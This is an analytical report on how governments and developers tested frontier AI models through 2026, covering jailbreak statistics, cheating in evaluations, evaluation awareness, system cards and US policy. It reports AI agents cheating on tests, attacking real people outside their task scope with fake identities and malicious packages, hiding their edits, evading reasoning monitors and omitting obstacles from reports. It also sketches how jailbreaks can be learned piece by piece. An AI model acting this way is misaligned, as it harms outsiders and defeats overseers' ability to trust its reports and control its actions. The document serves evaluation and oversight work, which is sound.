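Sometimes testers stop without finding a universal jailbreak. Given AISI's record up to December 2025, the natural explanation is that they ran out of time. The result shows only that these testers did not find one with the access and hours they had. How much more a developer or government can justifiably conclude from it also matters for the June 2026 tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

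*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that capability tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but beyond that support statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set. Similarly, one successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a series of failed attacks supports a numerical prediction only about attacks chosen in the same way.

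Statisticians have a simple formula for such a series, the *rule of three*. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This method works well for estimating how often a model answers harmful requests drawn at random from its normal traffic.

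An attack success rate of 1% would still leave little protection against a determined attacker. Someone who made 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough.

The bigger problem is that attackers can learn from the system's responses. Suppose a jailbreak has four parts, each with ten possible versions, and only one of the 10,000 combinations works. A tester who tries 300 combinations at random will miss it about 97% of the time and report a success rate below 1%, which is accurate, since the true rate is 0.01%. But if the system's responses reveal whether each part is right, an attacker can work out one part at a time, in at most ten tries each, and find the whole jailbreak within 40 tries. After that it works every time, and the attacker can sell it.

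The success rate depends on who chooses the attempts, and it can jump from almost zero to almost one after a single discovery. Good testers also learn from their failures, so 300 failed attempts by experts are much stronger evidence than 300 random ones, though there is no standard formula for how much stronger. It helps more to know the testers' hours, skills and access, how many flags they set off, and whether they were still making progress when they stopped.

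### Cheating in capability tests

In a capability test, a model can get the right answer in a way that the test was supposed to rule out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from 21 July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In a hacking test, for example, the model is supposed to break into only the targets that the testers have put in scope.

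The institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that each model went through 475 test runs. AISI did not prompt any of them to cheat. A separate language model, used as a monitor, searched the record of each run for cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples identified by people to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI therefore treats its figures as lower bounds.

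All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, or about 67 and 37 of each model's 475 runs. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that weren't the target or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI suspects that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

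Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable at a task than it is. AISI says its staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and that, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating inflated those results. This is a sensible check, but it can only remove cheating that the staff recognise.

When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The institute left two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

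METR (2026) had already run into the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model's score on METR's suite of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and whether it counted cheating runs as failures or successes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could publish these findings only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved the text.

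In the most serious case in AISI's study, staff had set up a test wrongly, so it had no solution. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and AISI tightened its security.

### Tests that reached real people

Four days after the study appeared, agents in another AISI test began to act against people unconnected with the test. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August 2026. Its staff had been comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must find protected data. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off, so that the test would show the models' full capability.

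In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

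Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs, and nine of those (21%) were affected. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would do such things, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

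AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs its instructions wrongly led the agent to conclude that there was no solution within the rules. The instructions also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, which had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. But a few agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The earlier alert, in a test that was also impossible to solve, should have been a strong reason to do so.

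AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution. It told GitHub, the platform where much of this happened, and planned an outside review by METR. In October it published follow-ups on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. A debate about legislation followed in Britain.

Developers had similar trouble in their own tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* recounts that OpenAI had already disclosed an attack by its models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity.

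All four happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner built for Anthropic. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

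Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing its task, and had been reckless about the harm it might do. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

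Anthropic has since added tests with no legitimate solution. It has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If it applies these requirements to government institutes, testers may have to show that their systems are secure before they get the access they need for useful tests.

### Signs that models recognise tests

AISI ran its next test of this behaviour entirely in simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute gave it hacking tasks in which another language model simulated the computers, websites and people it dealt with. The cyber classifiers were off again, but no action could reach the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported a higher rate of unauthorised attacks than with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. These included supply-chain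 attacks, which reach victims through software they install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

A simulation like this is safe, but the result is harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested, and there is growing evidence that models do. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company found more signs of "evaluation awareness" in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

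Models sometimes show in writing that they have noticed a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a category that includes written reasoning about how the model will be graded. Such remarks are easy to find, but they are incomplete evidence because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. An increase could mean that the model notices more tests or just that it comments on them more often. Mowshowitz argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, one should assume that future Astra models always know when they are being evaluated. A comparison of two models is limited evidence for such a broad assumption, but even a model that recognises only the most important tests is a problem for testers.

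A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In its December 2025 report, AISI said that some models could sandbag when told to, but that it had not seen any do so unprompted during its tests. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would do on a real network.

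Careful experiments can separate some of these explanations. A July 2025 AISI report, quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, criticised many tests of secret misbehaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 are a good example of a controlled experiment. The researchers kept the task the same, changed the evidence that the environment was real, and compared what the model did.

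But it is difficult to make a test look real. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Testers can at least make the setting more realistic. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers a simulated company network in which the designers had not planted an attack route. Both models found a way in. AISI had again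 switched off the cyber safeguards, so the test measures how well the models can attack such a network, not how often the public versions would refuse.

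## How government tests relate to developers' own red-teaming and system cards

OpenAI was the first to publish what AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, summarising the findings in the system card it released with the model on 3 September 2026. AISI posted its own account on 28 September, so for 25 days the public had only the developer's summary.

Outsiders depend on system cards partly because the testers keep their work secret while it is under way. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it used separate sets of code names for the companies and for individual pre-release exercises, and that only listed staff could see each company's material. This secrecy is reasonable because an unreleased model is a trade secret. But if a card doesn't mention government testing, outsiders can't tell whether any took place.

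### From a sentence to several pages

The 2024 cards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 mentioned government testing in a line or two and gave no results. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave no results, although Anthropic wrote that the institutes' tests had informed its choice of safety level for the model. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published two months later, did not name any government tester.

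By autumn 2026, OpenAI's system cards included findings from AISI's tests. The GPT-6 Astra card has one section on AISI's tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intends, and another on how easily people could monitor the model. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 Astra card also has a section on misalignment that AISI found.

| Model and date of card | Government testing described | Results in the card? | Main basis for release |
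|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK institute, near-final version | No | Anthropic's own safety level |
| o1, December 2024 | US and UK institutes | No | OpenAI's own risk rating |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | US and UK institutes | No | Anthropic's own safety level, which the tests "informed" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | None | No | Google's own tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI: misalignment and monitoring | Yes, with limitations | OpenAI's internal safeguards report |
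| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI: misalignment | Yes | OpenAI's own risk thresholds |

Developers have become more open about what government testers find, but they still base release decisions on their own assessments. OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group, a company committee, drew on an internal report about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and that OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. The public system card summarises that report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

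System cards also have no common format. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" because it lacked much of what Anthropic puts in its cards. A short passage on government testing is therefore weak evidence that the test was small.

### What OpenAI printed about GPT-6 Astra

AISI's main test put GPT-6 Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. A more explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. In the runs most likely to provoke such attacks, the model always mentioned what was in scope in its written reasoning, but often went ahead anyway. It usually asked the user for permission, but sometimes continued after getting only automated replies.

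A similar test by OpenAI gave the opposite impression. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second "flag", which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test software. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Both results can be right. OpenAI planted two services as bait, while AISI simulated a whole internet of possible victims, including the maintainers of open-source projects. OpenAI cautioned that its result of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. This is a good argument for having a second tester, because AISI based its scenario on recent real attacks by models and found a weakness that a sensible internal test had missed.

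OpenAI's presentation of the two results is less satisfactory. In the card's overview, it described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's contrary evidence appears only much further down. The card's summary of AISI's work also lacks the unfavourable comparison with older models that AISI published in its own post. AISI may have finished that comparison only after the launch, so the omission may not be OpenAI's fault. Still, a customer who read the card on the first day would have thought the new model was safer in this respect, when the government's comparison suggested the opposite.

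The institute sometimes publishes its results separately from the developer's. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quoted AISI's finding that the newly released GPT-5.5 was the most capable model on individual hacking tasks and could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra took longer, appearing on 1 December, two weeks after the release. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the model had solved the institute's simulated company network in all 12 runs, with safeguards off, and that the National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI had publicly placed the model in its highest risk category for hacking at launch, but the official warning would have been more useful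 before the release.

### Access, time and secret knowledge

A developer's staff can test a model throughout its training and read everything it writes. When OpenAI attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, its automated red-teamers could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard rules. OpenAI estimated that one part of this work took the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The estimate excludes the computing power that the attacking programs used.

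The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but had less access overall. OpenAI may already have fixed the most serious weaknesses, or the organisations may have had too little information to find them. If the system card had included only their result, the safeguards would have looked stronger than OpenAI knew them to be.

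Government testers get part of this access and usually far less time. AISI could read GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning in its misalignment tests. But in the interface for ordinary users, up to 80% of the summaries of that reasoning were missing in long simulated hacking runs. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring based on the summaries, including the monitoring it planned for its own hacking tests. It also could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it acts as an agent, the setting where monitoring matters most. AISI found that the model could control what it wrote in its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. These abilities would help a model evade a monitor, but AISI had not tested whether GPT-6 Astra actually does so and made no claim about it.

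Private testers have the same problem. Apollo Research, which checks AI models for deception, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested.

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio had longer with the next model, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact timetable. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found that an early version, running without its separate biological classifiers, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The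 versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection behind one that already worked.

Eighteen days were enough for a useful exchange because SecureBio reported after four days, while OpenAI could still change the model. If a tester reports everything at once just before launch, the developer must either delay the release or release a model with a known fault.

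Governments have more access to secret information than companies do. A company has to decide how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, and it may have little evidence to base that decision on. OpenAI set provisional danger thresholds for two of its new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Government testers could compare such thresholds with intelligence about what real weapons programmes lack. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was working on thresholds of this kind, each tied to a specific path to harm and to test results that would count as crossing it. Companies still set the thresholds that determine which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic, for example, treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to the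 model's September 2026 system card.

The incentives also differ, though the difference is not clear-cut. A developer loses money when it delays a model, but it also suffers if the model causes a scandal, so its staff have reasons to look hard for faults but no reason to publish them. A government institute needs the companies' consent, and it may also benefit from striking results that help justify its budget.

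### The risks that governments leave to developers

Much of the GPT-6 Astra card covers topics that government testers mostly don't examine, such as how the model treats teenagers, how it responds to people at risk of self-harm and how often it gets facts wrong. AISI said in 2024 that it focused on the risks with the greatest potential for harm and on areas where a government has special expertise, and that it tried not to duplicate others' work. OpenAI can test these other topics with real conversations from its own users, which a government can't easily get.

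Misalignment is a harder case because the potential harm is large. In the United States, the division of labour is fairly clear. CAISI's official duties concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, where the concern is what a person could do with the model. Misalignment tests examine what the model does when nobody has told it to cause harm, and the best material for this is inside the company. To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reran more than 54,000 programming tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. An outside tester would need the employees' confidential work to repeat this comparison and the model's full reasoning to interpret the results.

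Britain's AISI published misalignment tests of three Claude models in November 2025, and in April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. By July its staff were also testing attacks on the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. The monitoring work covers a risk that pre-release review usually misses, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its public release.

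A developer can act at that earlier stage without asking anyone. OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model like GPT-6 Astra must pass before employees can use it, and an initial period of restricted use after that. It also paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI took these steps in response to its models' attack on Hugging Face during testing.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

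The clearest example of a developer stopping its own model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the same month GPT-6 Astra was released, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the new model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the tests had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

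OpenAI gave up a flagship product because of its own test results, which suggests that internal red-teaming can affect release decisions. The company still released another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, which is covered in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026). In November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Developers write system cards for models they release, so the public has a long document about GPT-6 Astra and only a few sentences about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that failed. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two sets of results to see what standard OpenAI applied. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's finding of simulated attacks on outsiders, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over problems that sound similar. The second model may have been much worse, or the standard may have changed within a month.

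OpenAI's statements about monitoring raise the same difficulty. In the September card, it acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned. It did not specify the limit. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading monitors in some tests. That may well have been within the limit, but such a promise constrains a company only to the extent that someone can tell when it has been broken.

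Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with plainly admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. He doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. The new model scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered fairly misaligned, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

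### METR reviews Anthropic's reasoning

An outsider can also examine a developer's argument instead of testing the model again. METR did this in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

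METR's agreement is much less reassuring given its reasons. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reason gets weaker as developers make each new model more capable. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

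METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, even if everything in the published report was accurate.

A government capability test would not have found this weakness. Even a perfect measurement of a Claude model's hacking skill by CAISI would not show whether Anthropic would notice the model misbehaving on the company's own computers. A reviewer needs internal records and the company's reasoning about them to judge that. METR saw enough of both to reach a critical conclusion, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see them.

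### Late and missing cards

Developers do not always publish a model card when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. The delay was part of what the 60 British lawmakers complained about that August. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in late August. Customers who started using either model in the weeks before its card came out had to decide without it.

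OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, but it left the company to decide which of its models needed a card.

A developer can also change a card after publishing it. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had run the original test with a wrong setting. It recorded the change in a public log, as it had two weeks earlier when it rewrote parts of the alignment section. Such corrections are good, but readers who relied on the card on launch day had some wrong numbers.

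Government testers can miss a release, as the British institute (AISI) did in early 2024, when most of the big developers were not yet sharing their models. AISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public, and it has tested open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found them about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. But these tests come too late for the developer to fix the published weights.

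### A test as a credential

A developer can gain trust just by mentioning a government test. The phrase "tested by the AI Security Institute" suggests that officials examined the model and were satisfied, even if they had only two weeks, tested only hacking and found serious problems. The developer decides whether to mention the test, which findings to publish and how prominently. The institutes can publish their own results, but in the cases above they often did so after the launch, when people had already formed a first impression.

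The AI Security Institute has contributed to the ambiguity. In a single 2024 passage, it ruled out treating its tests as certificates and listed support for public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. Both positions are defensible, but the second is more useful for a company's marketing.

A good reply to this worry is that nobody can test everything before a launch, and a developer that got only criticism for publishing partial results might stop publishing any. The GPT-6 Astra card strongly supports this reply. In a document meant to accompany its most important product, OpenAI printed AISI's account of fake identities and malicious code, along with AISI's own list of limitations, including the tests it had not completed. Readers who reached those pages could judge the model better than if OpenAI had said nothing.

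The reply works for partial results, but much less well for cards that mention only that a test took place. The o1 card reported that two governments had tested the model, but not how the model had done. Such a mention gives the developer some of the government's credibility and the reader almost no information. It would be more useful if the developer added which version the testers had, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether they were free to publish.

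An evaluator's freedom to publish its own findings may matter most. SecureBio published its own account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which covered an early version that rarely refused requests. METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a government institute published its results on the day of release, even in a page or two, the developer would have much less control over what the public hears first.

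## Spring 2026: Mythos, new US agreements and the June executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. The model could find "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks with little human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these skills were the main reason for holding the model back. The company instead created a programme called Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

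Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to keep the model off general sale. A developer less worried about hacking might have released it.

The card also shows how much models had improved since the joint tests of 2024, when o1 solved 45% of the 40 Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic ran 35 of those challenges, and Mythos Preview solved every one on all ten attempts. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer very informative about the best models.

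### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

The British institute tested the model before the announcement and published its results in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It used "capture the flag" challenges again, but much harder ones than in 2024. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

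Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget could probably get further.

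The model failed on another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial controls, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with them.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated networks in its tests had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network.

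Anthropic's card describes results from an unnamed outside tester that closely match these, including the failure on the industrial network. The card mentions that "government organizations" tested the model for hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not identify which tester made which findings.

In May AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and their nine completions fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence.

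Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes an "early" version from a much stronger "April" version that went to Glasswing participants. AISI's first test probably used the early version, in which case its April figures understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using. A review can go out of date in this way even when the developer hasn't announced a new model.

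AISI was also running out of hard tests. It estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every run, even with a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not determine the model's limit.

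### The administration changes its mind

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which told developers to test their models and share the results with the government. By early May 2026 the White House was weighing a formal federal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change of view to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest in public. Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reported that he wanted future models to go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market, so Hassett was proposing that developers need government permission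 to release a model, not just that models be tested.

Some federal agencies had access to Mythos and others did not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA was using the model, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose role includes helping to protect banks and power plants, did not have it, though Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. No published procedure yet existed for officials to influence who got a model.

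CAISI had reportedly been testing Mythos too, but it does not appear to have published any findings. It did publish an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

### The agreements of 5 May

Four days later CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the 2024 agreements as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The five companies, which did not include Meta, made most of the leading American models.

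The announcement gives more detail about testing methods than the one from 2024. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the kind of access that the British institute had asked for in 2024. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which testers need when checking whether a model could get into a particular weapons system or foreign network. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts.

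By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Others may have taken place after release, because CAISI gave the figure right after describing both pre-release and post-release testing. It did not list the models or say how long it spent on each, and the public had seen detailed results for only a handful.

The announcement presents the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements". Nothing in it would require a company to delay a release, even if CAISI found a serious problem shortly before launch.

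Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its notice of the new agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported an error page at the notice's old address on 11 May, and later a redirect to CAISI's website. At the time, officials were fighting over who should do the testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person describing a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, by Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026).

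### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May in front of executives from the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

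*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump in the hours before. OpenAI, however, reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The leaked draft was already voluntary and barred a licensing scheme. Its most demanding provision gave the government early access to the most capable models for "at least 90 days", according to SiliconANGLE, or up to 90, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

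On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the two texts as otherwise largely similar. It calls the cut a likely compromise between officials worried about security and those who shared the industry's fear of regulation.

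### Section 3, clause by clause

The order's provisions on frontier models are in Section 3, which gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the benchmark and the framework described below. They must consult several others, including NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, though the order does not name CAISI itself.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. This most naturally means that the director decides which models are covered. In a June letter, the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, instead took it to mean that the director decides when to share test results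 with developers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Under the order, agencies share those results "as appropriate", so developers are not guaranteed to learn their models' scores.

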